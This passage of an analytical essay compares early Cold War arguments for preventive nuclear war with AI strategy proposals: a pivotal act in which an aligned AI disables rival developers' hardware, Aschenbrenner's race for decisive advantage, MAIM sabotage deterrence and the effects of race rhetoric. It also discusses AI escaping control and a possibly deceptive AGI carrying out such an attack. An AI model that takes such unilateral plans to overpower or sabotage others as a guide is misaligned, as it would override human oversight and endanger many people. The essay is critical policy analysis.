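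In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch agrees that no weak act would be enough, but thinks many states and companies could each make part of the change, in what he calls a pivotal process. His simplified example is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could disable equipment running rogue AI with electromagnetic pulses. He thinks a single laboratory planning such a thing would frighten its competitors into racing. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these things are. His challenge is fair, since a proposal may sound mild only because its author has not yet said how anyone would enforce it.

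A 2025 proposal involves no enforcement by the AI. The reasoning is that people whose chips had been ruined would build new ones, so the usual kind of pivotal act would have to include suppressing them indefinitely. In the alternative, a "gentle foom" (slang for an AI's very rapid self-improvement), an aligned superintelligence would demonstrate its abilities without hurting anyone, explain the danger and the possible remedies, and switch itself off. People would then decide whether to regulate AI. This avoids the tyranny but gives up any guarantee that the danger ends. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, one country deciding against regulation would be enough to bring the danger back.

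### Bostrom on decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to achieve "complete world domination". An actor that fully used this advantage would create a singleton, his term for a world order in which a single decision-making body at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could in principle be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI.

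People who have the advantage may still not use it to seize power, because the consequences would be too severe or because they are unsure of success. Conspirators must also fear that a smaller group among them will overthrow the rest. Bostrom's example is the United States at the end of the Second World War, which could have established a singleton but for the moral, economic, political and human consequences of a nuclear war of conquest. An AI might be less inhibited by such concerns.

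The example overstates the American position. The United States had a nuclear monopoly, but with so few bombs it probably did not have a decisive strategic advantage. Similarly, a state could be the only one with advanced AI and still be unable to dominate anyone with it.

For states, Bostrom's conclusion is mostly a warning. Later in the book, he argues that AI projects should collaborate, partly because competitors in a close race would be tempted to neglect safety.

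### Aschenbrenner's race

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, starts from a similar idea of decisive advantage and concludes that the United States must gain that advantage first. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a lead in technology can do. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

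He then supposes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year would bring at least ten years of progress at the old pace, so a lead of two or three years would match the Gulf War gap. That calculation does not support his stronger claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. At ten times the old pace, a three-month lead equals only two and a half years of ordinary progress, and armies often face enemies whose equipment is that much newer.

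A lead of a few months would be decisive only if AI progress sped up sharply. If AI capability doubles every year, a developer three months ahead has a system about 19 per cent more capable than its rival's. If it doubles every month, the system is eight times as capable. Aschenbrenner accordingly argues that such a lead could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which the leader could have substantially superhuman systems while its rival still had roughly human-level ones. He adds that superhuman hacking alone might then shut down an opponent's forces.

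He extends the claim to countries with nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. The leader could then disarm its rival without heavy losses of its own. (Fearon, for one, doubts that even superintelligence could do this.)

Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to protect their methods and models from theft, build their largest data centres in the United States and work with the armed forces and intelligence services. He thinks China could otherwise catch up by stealing the methods and building power plants faster. He recommends neither an attack on China nor an early treaty, which he regards as too unstable because either side could gain the decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. Instead, he wants the United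 States to aim for a lead of about two years and use some of that time for safety, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. Once its victory was clear, the United States would offer to share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs if China accepted rules on safety and nonproliferation.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the argument for racing before rejecting it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Under these assumptions, countries face a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's illustrative numbers, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with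 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further assumption, that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. If they cannot, the winner of the race is no better off than the loser. The risk of losing control is Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting a lead long enough to allow a slowdown.

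The deal Aschenbrenner plans is the least convincing part of his argument. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* presents the Baruch Plan as a benign way for the United States to have turned its nuclear monopoly into a world government. Aschenbrenner's plan follows much the same order, in which the United States gains the advantage first and makes the offer afterward. Einstein's objection to the Baruch Plan also applies here, because the United States would again decide for itself when to share. In Fearon's terms this is a commitment problem, since nobody could hold the United States to a promise of noninterference once it could dominate everyone. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes Aschenbrenner as saying that the stakes include "whether the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] survives". Party leaders who believed this would have a strong reason to act before the offer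 arrived. Aschenbrenner acknowledges the danger in his last footnote, where he writes that there will be a big incentive to disable an enemy's AI clusters before they pull irreversibly ahead.

### Sabotage as deterrence

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt, and Wang built a strategy on that incentive. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the strategy mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. States would deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage projects that might achieve it.

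A rival has two reasons to make the threat. The leading state could control superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control and endanger everyone, including itself. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes the second point from China's perspective, arguing that a superintelligence that escaped American control would be no better for China than American dominance. MAIM therefore depends less than Aschenbrenner's plan on whether anyone can control superintelligence, because a rival would want to stop the project either way.

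The threatened measures escalate from espionage, which states already practise, to covert sabotage of AI training. Open attacks that physically disable AI facilities are among the most severe. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja explain that each step is partly meant to show a rival that other states are growing alarmed and are willing to go further. They want states to discuss in advance which developments would provoke which response, and to add inspections and other verification later.

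The clearest trigger that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes for sabotaging a rival's AI project is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. The paper cites projections that this would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. It also argues that sabotage is feasible, because data centres are large and hard to hide, security at most laboratories is lax and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Critics dispute much of this.

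Hendrycks and Khoja concede that MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM a state stops a rival's project before it succeeds. They still call it deterrence because the threat of sabotage is meant to change the rival's decision, ideally without any sabotage taking place.

The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma show when that could work. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to a country and successful racing is worth 4. If d is the chance of sabotage and x is what the racer has left afterwards, racing is worth

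4(1 − d) + xd.

Restraint is the better choice if the chance of sabotage is above one in four when x is 0, or above one in two when x is 2. When x is 3, racing is never worse than restraint, however likely the sabotage.

Some critics think x is close to that last case. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, object that a country loses about as much if its project is sabotaged as it would by stopping voluntarily, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a racing country would also have to pay to protect its project, and would face further escalation if it carried on, both of which would lower x. This reply is reasonable, but it means that deterrence depends mostly on the higher steps of the ladder, which are the most likely to start a war.

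Hendrycks and Khoja call the policy preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Strictly, such attacks are preventive, but their argument is better than the label suggests. If superintelligence arrived quickly and made resistance impossible, a state that waited until an attack was imminent would have waited too long. This fits one part of Walzer's test, that waiting would greatly magnify the risk.

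Walzer also requires a manifest intent to injure, which is harder to establish. Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, so sabotage would be self-defence. Burnham argued similarly when he declared that the third world war had already begun. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a state that hardens its data centres and refuses inspections confirms its "belligerent intentions". But a state that expects sabotage would harden its data centres even if it meant no harm, just as Soviet leaders who feared an American attack had reason to arm.

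### The premises compared

The case for preventive nuclear war depended on four beliefs: that disaster would come without action, that the chance to prevent it would soon pass, that action would succeed, and that the world would be better afterwards. Each AI proposal includes a version of all four beliefs.

| | Nuclear advocates | Pivotal act | Race by a state | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The United States and its allies | The first developer with a powerful AI it can control | The United States, with its allies | Any capable state whose rival nears superintelligence |
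| Inevitability | Two hostile nuclear powers will eventually fight | Someone will eventually build an AI that kills everyone | Someone will build superintelligence, and early treaties will not hold | States will not sit still while a rival gains total dominance |
| Closing window | Until the first Soviet bomb, or until the Soviet arsenal grows | Three months to two years with few competitors | While the United States leads China, ideally by two years | From the start of an intelligence recursion to superintelligence |
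| Feasible strike | America would win an atomic war, or Moscow would yield to the threat | An aligned AI could stop all other developers | No strike at first, but the winner could disarm even a nuclear power | States can already disrupt data centres and chip supplies |
| Better world afterwards | World government or American supremacy | Humanity survives | Democracies set the rules and share the benefits | A balance of power, then verified limits on AI |

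Some forms of the inevitability premise are easier to check than others. Yudkowsky's forecast is about what happens when many developers have dangerous AI, and by his own account no one would survive the first failure. The forecast behind MAIM is about how governments behave. The lower steps of the escalation it predicts would come well before superintelligence, so intelligence services at least could see whether states were taking them.

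The advocates of preventive nuclear war already had bombs, but they overestimated what a few dozen could do. Yudkowsky describes the power a developer would need for a pivotal act, but he thinks nobody knows how to build an AI that could use it safely. MAIM requires much less, because an attacker only has to break something. Sabotage may therefore be more tempting than atomic war was, especially to a state that thinks its early steps will go unnoticed.

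MAIM also has the most modest goal. Russell and Burnham wanted a single authority over the decisive weapon, and Aschenbrenner wants democracies to hold it. Hendrycks and Khoja want several states to remain able to stop one another, roughly the condition Russell thought could not last. They partly agree with him, since they expect MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with verification. They also accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

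## The case against advocating decisive action with AI

In 1947 Einstein asked Russell to change an article partly because he feared that publishing it would make preventive war more likely. Some critics of decisive action with AI similarly argue that a plan to overpower every rival does harm before anyone carries it out, because rivals hear of it and react. Others argue that merely describing AI development as a race can start one.

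### Critch's argument against planning a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued against the idea of a pivotal act in a 2022 online post, the predecessor of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He was writing for effective altruists and rationalists, overlapping communities where many people worry about human extinction from AI. Dozens of people had given him an argument much like Yudkowsky's. They said that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware, for example with nanotechnology or with drones carrying small electromagnetic pulse devices.

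Critch accepts the premise but would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows", because the group with the AGI is not the only one that could stop the others. With that change, the conclusion no longer follows. A company approaching AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities first. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can then help regulate AI. The argument leaves out this step and assumes that the company must do everything itself.

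His objection also covers nonviolent acts, because he counts as force anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. This includes hacking, tiny robots that wreck chips without hurting anyone, and large amounts of AI-generated propaganda meant to get a competitor shut down by law.

Critch then describes what would happen to an organisation that merely intended to do this. It would have to hire people willing to take a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, so other institutions would not want to work with it. Its staff would come to distrust one another as the team grew, because a new employee with a different opinion might look like a future traitor. In his second post he adds that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such employees might slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company. If the organisation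 got a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut it down or defend themselves.

The company's competitors would expect the winner to control the future and impose its own theory of AI safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. They might even fear for their physical safety, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong. By Fearon's reasoning, they would also have a motive to strike first, because the company is planning a large, sudden shift in power.

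These are predictions, and Critch offers no example of a laboratory that adopted the plan and suffered for it. In 2022 he was relieved that the successful laboratories, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to want a pivotal act.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he objects to AI companies planning to build and use these tools, partly because the AGI carrying out the attack might itself be deceptive or have the wrong goals.

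A public authority would be more accountable than a company, but a foreign government could fear it just as much. One commenter on the second post asked what a shutdown system based in the United States would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. If the system attacked without permission, the target country might not care whether a company or a government had built it.

### Comparing a unilateral plan with an international one

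John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, answered in the comments that Critch had listed problems with a unilateral plan without comparing it with the alternative. He argued that someone who prefers an international plan has to show either that acting alone would be so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that acting alone would not reduce that chance much more than acting together. Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act and ignoring the harm done by intending it beforehand. Wentworth said he had allowed for that harm and still thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of completing a pivotal act by "multiple orders of magnitude".

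Wentworth is right that a list of harms is not a comparison, so the table compares two plans using invented numbers. Suppose that if people pursue an international plan, there is a 30 per cent chance that racing causes a catastrophe before anyone can complete the plan, and that pursuing a unilateral plan raises this chance to 50 per cent. If there is still time to act, the unilateral plan has a 10 per cent chance of success and the international plan has a 2 per cent chance.

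| Plan | Survival if only a successful plan can save anyone | Survival if there is also a 30 per cent chance of surviving after the plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | 0.5 × 0.10 = 5% | 0.5 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.3) = 18.5% |
| International | 0.7 × 0.02 = 1.4% | 0.7 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3) = 22% |

In the first column, the unilateral plan is better despite the harm it does. In the second, the international plan is better because extra racing also destroys futures in which humanity would have survived without any plan. The dispute therefore depends heavily on Yudkowsky's premise that nobody survives unless somebody stops the other projects. Critch comes close to accepting this premise, which makes his position harder to defend.

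But Wentworth's own estimate needs more support. If acting alone is at least a hundred times as likely to succeed as the international plan, the international plan has at most a 1 per cent chance, since no probability can exceed 100 per cent. That is a very confident forecast about politics, much like Russell's certainty that failed diplomacy would lead to war.

Another commenter doubted that acting alone was easier. If a company destroyed the world's AI chips, every government would treat it as an enemy and could rebuild the chip factories. The company would need an AI that could defeat every army and then govern, or at least persuade governments to go along. Making such an AI safe might be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. If so, the unilateral plan's advantage would be much smaller than the enormous one Wentworth claimed, if it had any.

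### The example of dangerous virus research

The missing step in Critch's argument depends on governments responding to evidence. Wentworth's counterexample was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that can make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. The danger was well known and people had proposed many rules, yet the world had not banned it. He thought AI would be harder still, because its worst problems are hard to notice, unlike a plague. AI also has an enormous economic incentive behind it. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, and called emergency shutdown tools "obviously impossible in real life".

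This is a good reason to doubt that a frightening demonstration would be enough. But it is only one example, and governments may react differently to a threat to their own power. One commenter suggested that states would find a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government more alarming than virus research. Another replied that COVID-19 had strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China, and that a deadlier disease could do far worse.

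A commenter also argued that planning a pivotal act may be harmful even if regulation is very unlikely to work. The failure to ban risky virus research is evidence against regulation working, but it has little bearing on whether planning a pivotal act is harmful.

Wentworth also argued about consent, in response to a critic who had compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that made people more willing to support a ban. He proposed a better comparison, a harmless virus that made everyone immune to all other viruses. If it worked as advertised, he thought people should obviously release it, since official approval would take at least a decade and many would die in the meantime. But he had set the technical problems aside for the sake of argument. In practice, the people releasing the virus would not know it was harmless, just as a company would not know its first AGI was safe, and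 outside approval exists partly to catch mistakes about safety.

### If someone already has the option

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea. But he thought someone who unexpectedly found such an act within reach should perhaps take it, because they would have learned that competitors were probably close behind and that regulation had failed to prevent the situation. Alexander suggested spreading a norm that good people in this position should act. He did not think this would worsen the race, because bad people would ignore any norm and good people would be just as happy for another good person to get there first.

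As moral advice for an individual, this is hard to reject. If waiting really meant extinction and the AI really were safe, it would be strange to refuse to use it just because the act was extreme. But publicizing the norm would also announce an intention to act on it. Competitors would learn that any safety-minded laboratory might attack them once it could, which would bring back the fear and racing that Critch describes. Restricting the norm to good people would not reassure them, because most developers consider themselves good.

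Alexander acknowledged that a team might act without being sure that its AI was aligned, and asked whether there was any reason to expect systematic bias in teams' judgments about this. One reason, which applies even if every team is honest and competent, is the "unilateralist's curse" that Rendall and colleagues point to: the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome for everyone. Suppose that five teams each have an AI that is not safe enough to use, and that each has a one in five chance of wrongly concluding that it is. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one team acts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Disaster is therefore probable if each team acts on its own judgment, even though each has a modest error rate. Asking the other four teams first would catch most of these errors, though it would also give them time to interfere.

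### How talk of a race could start one

Critch's argument concerns people who intend to defeat everyone else. The Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already made a broader argument about language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that both an actual AI race and merely calling AI development a race might lead people to cut corners on safety and might make conflict more likely. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeats this point and adds that competitors come to see one another as enemies, or at least as threats.

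Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh develops the argument in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book on AI. He takes the idea of a decisive strategic advantage seriously, and in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues he calls it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. The fiction of the title, in his view, is that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

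A small change to the payoffs used earlier for the race between two countries shows how a false story could become true. Each country again gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. But suppose a country that races alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, because it might lose control of an AI it built in a hurry. If p is the chance that the rival is racing, holding back is worth 3(1 − p) and racing is worth 2.5(1 − p) + 2p. Holding back is better only if p is below 0.2.

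Two countries that trust each other will therefore both hold back. If American leaders come to believe there is a 30 per cent chance that China is racing, they will race too. Chinese leaders will see this and have good reason to race as well. Both countries end up with a payoff of 2 instead of 3, and the original claim that China was racing now looks correct.

Under the earlier payoffs, where racing alone was worth 4, each country would race whatever it believed about the other, so talk about what the rival was doing would make no difference. The argument that rhetoric can start a race therefore depends on leaders preferring mutual restraint to winning. Rhetoric might change that preference too. An American who says that superintelligence will bring permanent dominance is also telling Chinese officials how much they would gain by winning. If they believe it, the value they put on racing alone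 could rise from 2.5 to 4, and reassurance about American intentions would no longer stop them from racing.

Race rhetoric can also weaken safety rules at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents officials and companies using the contest with China to argue against regulation, and calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice". Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with European-style rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes the campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". This is also a problem for Critch's alternative,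 because the outsiders who are supposed to regulate AI may decide not to, for fear of falling behind China.

### How good the evidence is

There is strong evidence that Americans use claims about Chinese AI to get what they want. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. But people who stand to gain from a claim about China can still be right, so evidence about what China is doing matters more.

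That evidence mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a serious state project would probably require. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a secret programme would not appear in a published plan. Rendall and colleagues write that China is not obviously racing, "at any rate in public".

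They add that the American government has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. The clearest race may be among companies. Another of Ó hÉigeartaigh's essays is titled *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. A story about China could still speed up that race by giving the companies a patriotic reason not to slow down.

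There is much less evidence that the story has changed what China does. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the United States published its AI Action Plan in 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. This is one person's account, but it describes a plausible way for the harm to spread.

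The two halves of Ó hÉigeartaigh's case are also in tension. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since at least 2017. If China is still not racing after nine years of this, the rhetoric has been less powerful than its critics fear. If China has started to race, the race is no longer a fiction. The critics could reply that leaders had little reason to care about AGI until recently, and that the danger grows as AGI comes to seem more achievable. That seems reasonable, but it makes the argument mostly a warning about what the rhetoric could do in the future.

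An article in Lawfare argues that "race" is the wrong metaphor for military AI, because dangerous abilities keep accumulating with no fixed finish line. It also argues that knowledge about AI leaks, so rivals quickly copy it. If this is right, talk of winning misleads governments even when both sides really are competing. Aschenbrenner would answer that an intelligence explosion is the finish line, because the leader could then pull too far ahead for rivals to catch up by copying.

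### Whether people should discuss such plans

Critch argues that an AI company should not adopt a plan to overpower its rivals. He does not claim that nobody should discuss such plans, and he sets out the argument for a pivotal act in detail before explaining why he rejects it.

Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still worried that people would learn to treat a large part of strategy as villainous and unmentionable. In a comment on Critch's second post, he guessed that most people who think a pivotal act is necessary already keep quiet about it because they fear the reaction. Their reasoning then gets no criticism. If they are right that someone must act, the developer might have to choose a plan at the last minute, without the decades of careful thought that could have improved it.

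Bensinger also distinguished between an action that causes little harm and one that leaves people safer. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests, which prevented any harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. A taboo on pivotal acts might similarly make the projects that obeyed it less dangerous while leaving the world in more danger from projects that ignored it.

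His case for open discussion succeeds, and the debate provides some evidence for it. Because Yudkowsky published his example of burning all GPUs, commenters could point out that people would build new ones. A small group planning in private could have missed this objection or not wanted to hear it. Military planners have the same problem when they study preventive war in classified papers, as American officers did in the 1950s.

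But Bensinger's argument does not rebut Critch's. Public debate can improve a plan, or expose it as a bad one, even if no company intends to carry it out. The speaker also matters, because competitors may have much more to fear when the head of a leading laboratory weighs the case for disabling every AI project than when a philosopher does. Similarly, critics of race rhetoric can ask politicians and companies for better evidence about China without asking anyone to stop studying the competition.

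Listeners may still confuse discussion with advocacy. Some of Russell's audience at Westminster School forgot the condition he had attached to war, and many readers took Yudkowsky's GPU example for a plan. Critch had met people who said that a laboratory should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. Some said when pressed that of course they didn't mean it, but at least a dozen did. He asked people to stop making such ambiguous jokes, because outsiders who could not tell them from real proposals might become seriously frightened as AI improved.

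## How preventive war entered American military and policy papers, 1945–1954

Inside the American government, too, proposals for war were often hard to distinguish from remarks about it. In secret memoranda, published reports and journal articles between 1946 and 1954, generals, admirals and officials wrote about striking the Soviet Union first. Few called this preventive war, and several insisted they were describing defence. The table lists the main examples and whether each was a discussion of the idea, an official study or adopted policy.

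| Date | Document or speech | Audience | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1946 | General Groves's memorandum on the future army | Officials, later Baruch's delegation | Discussion |
| June 1946 | Baruch's demand for sure punishment of violators | The United Nations | Adopted as a negotiating position, but never in force |
| 1947 | Strategic Bombing Survey volume on the Pacific air war | The public | Discussion |
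| 1947 | Final report on the Crossroads atomic tests | The Joint Chiefs and the president | Study, with advice that never became policy |
| 1947–1950 | Air University articles and lectures | Mostly Air Force officers | Discussion |
| April 1948 | Admiral Ofstie's memorandum | The Navy's General Board | Discussion, in secret |
| April 1950 | General Kenney's letter | The Air Force chief of staff | Discussion, in secret |
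| August 1950 | Matthews's speech and Anderson's interview | The public | Discussion, which the government disowned |
| 1953–1954 | Project Control | The Air Staff and the CIA | Study |

Only Baruch's plan became policy. It offered a treaty but included punishment for countries that broke it, and one senior American official thought that punishing the Soviet Union would mean war.

### Groves and an enforced monopoly

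General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the war. In a memorandum dated 2 January 1946, he argued that a realistic United States would let only firm allies it trusted completely make or possess atomic weapons. If any other country started to make them, he wrote, the United States would destroy that country's capacity to do so before it became a threat. Such an attack would have been preventive because it would have responded to the start of a weapons programme, years before the country could have used a bomb.

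Groves described what a realistic country would do and complained that Americans seemed to be idealists. He was arguing against the policy he expected, not reporting one he had orders to carry out.

The memorandum reached policymakers. It is the first document in *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, part of the State Department's *Foreign Relations* series of official papers. Groves sent it to John Hancock of Baruch's delegation on 10 June 1946, according to an editorial note in that series to a letter from Admiral William Leahy. Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations four days later. He had been asking military leaders for advice since May, so the memorandum probably came too late to shape the plan much.

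The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, also thought that time was short, but they drew a milder conclusion. In early 1946 they approved *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission*, which advised American representatives at the United Nations. The *Guidance*, drafted by planners who had consulted Groves, estimated that a great power starting from scratch would need fifteen to twenty years to build a bomb alone, or five to seven if more advanced countries supplied specialised equipment. It warned that American pre-eminence "will wane with the passage of time" and called for the United States to lead negotiations on international control before others had the bomb.

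The planners doubted that international control of atomic weapons would work. No great power would trust foreign inspectors, they wrote, and even an inspection system that was 99 per cent effective would guarantee nothing. Sanctions against a country caught cheating were therefore "equally vital". But the Soviet Union could veto sanctions in the United Nations Security Council, so the other countries would have to agree on them separately, and by then the United Nations system would have broken down. The planners thought the ultimate solution was a world state, "as yet apparently unattainable". Bertrand Russell was making much the same argument in public, though he hoped that threats could bring about a world state.

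### How punishment entered the plan for international control

The first American plan for international control of atomic energy came from a committee led by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, dated 16 March 1946, proposed an international authority that would own or run all dangerous atomic work, from the mines onward. The two groups did not trust inspection alone. Acheson later explained that an inspector touring a nationally owned plant could not tell what it was for until the last stages of production, which went so fast that the discovery would come too late. If the authority alone could lawfully operate such plants, the existence of one run by anyone else would itself be a warning.

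The report did not cover what should happen after the warning. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, describes this lack of enforcement provisions as intentional. This left each country free to decide how to respond.

Hancock noticed the gap on 5 April, when Oppenheimer visited Baruch's home to explain the report. Oppenheimer thought the proposed system "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system", but wanted to make an honourable offer and see whether the Russians would cooperate. He trusted the American people to act quickly if a country broke the rules. In his *Memorandum of Conversation*, Hancock doubted this. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming in the 1930s, and nobody had gone to war over it. He thought attacking a country with atomic bombs because it had broken an agreement would put a great strain on "the moral fibre of America".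 He called this "the crux of the issue before us".

On 24 May, Baruch wrote to seven senior commanders for their views. Leahy, the president's chief of staff, replied that only fear of punishment would make countries want to keep the treaty. He proposed outlawing the use of atomic bombs except to retaliate for an unlawful atomic attack, and then only after a majority vote of the Security Council that no country could veto. He also called for "automatic and certain punishment" of treaty violations in general. He wanted the United States to accept no limit on making bombs until peace treaties with its former enemies were in force and inspection had been shown to work.

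In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, Baruch (1946) kept the idea of an international authority and added punishment for violations. Punishment had to be "immediate, swift, and sure", and no country could use a veto to escape it. His list of violations began with illegal possession or use of a bomb and also included illegal possession of bomb material, seizure of one of the authority's plants, interference with the authority's work and running unlicensed projects.

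Most of these violations would come well before an attack. Baruch estimated that a country seizing a plant might need twelve months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret, and he presumed nobody would start a war with only one bomb. He still thought the time for "preventive action or punishment" would be too short for a long debate. Military punishment would therefore be a preventive attack, though one the target had agreed to in advance by signing the treaty. Force is easier to justify under Walzer's standard in such a case than in an ordinary arms race, because the violator has broken a formal limit.

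Baruch left the severity of the punishment to the countries that would negotiate the treaty, and did not say it had to be military. A week later a reporter asked President Truman whether he endorsed Baruch's proposal, including what it said about the veto. Truman replied, "Including all the provisions which are in it" (press conference transcript, Truman Library, 1946). Sure punishment was now American policy, but only as part of a treaty that the Soviet Union never signed.

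### What sure punishment would have meant

Acheson thought Baruch had made a mistake. *Memorandum of Conversation*, by John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation, records a three-hour conversation on 2 November 1946 in which Acheson complained that Baruch's staff had trapped themselves in a "cul-de-sac". He said people kept asking for an automatic sanction, but none existed because there was no authority above the great powers.

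Acheson extended the argument by asking who would break the treaty. Everyone had the Soviet Union in mind, not small countries. If it broke the treaty, the signatories would quickly divide into a Soviet bloc and an American one, and the result would be war between two sides of roughly equal strength. The same two blocs already faced each other without a treaty, so a clause on punishment would add little.

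Acheson saw two approaches to the Soviet Union. The United States could patiently try to draw it into cooperation, or it could "plan to lick the hell out of them in 10 or 15 years". He said that the government was committed to patience but had to be ready for the alternative if patience failed. His timetable was very different from that of Russell or Groves. By the Joint Chiefs' estimates, the Soviet Union might well have its own bombs by then, so Acheson was not thinking of a war to preserve the American nuclear monopoly.

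The proposals differ most clearly when applied to the Soviet bomb project, which was already under way in 1946. Under Groves's rule, the United States would have attacked it. Russell would have sent an ultimatum. Baruch's plan would have allowed no punishment, because the Soviet Union had signed no agreement that its project could violate.

Some of Baruch's military advisers were already thinking about what might follow a Soviet refusal. On 22 August 1946 his delegation met a group of senior officers that included Groves and General George Kenney, then head of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force. According to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), Groves wanted the negotiations to show the world that Russia had every chance to accept. If it then refused, he said, the United States could be sure of support, especially from American scientists, for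 "any course of action we might then find necessary". Nobody at the meeting asked him what action he meant. Given what he had written in January, he may have had an attack in mind, but he may equally have meant a larger arsenal or an alliance.

The officers also discussed how to punish a violator if the treaty had abolished all atomic bombs. Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stock in trust for the Security Council. Another participant observed that if all bombs were illegal and destroyed, the world would have a longer warning before anyone could use one. Admiral Turner then pointed out that reprisal would be faster and more effective if some bombs still existed. Keeping bombs for reprisal would therefore have shortened the warning. The meeting settled nothing, and the question no longer mattered once the negotiations had failed.

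### "Defensive action"

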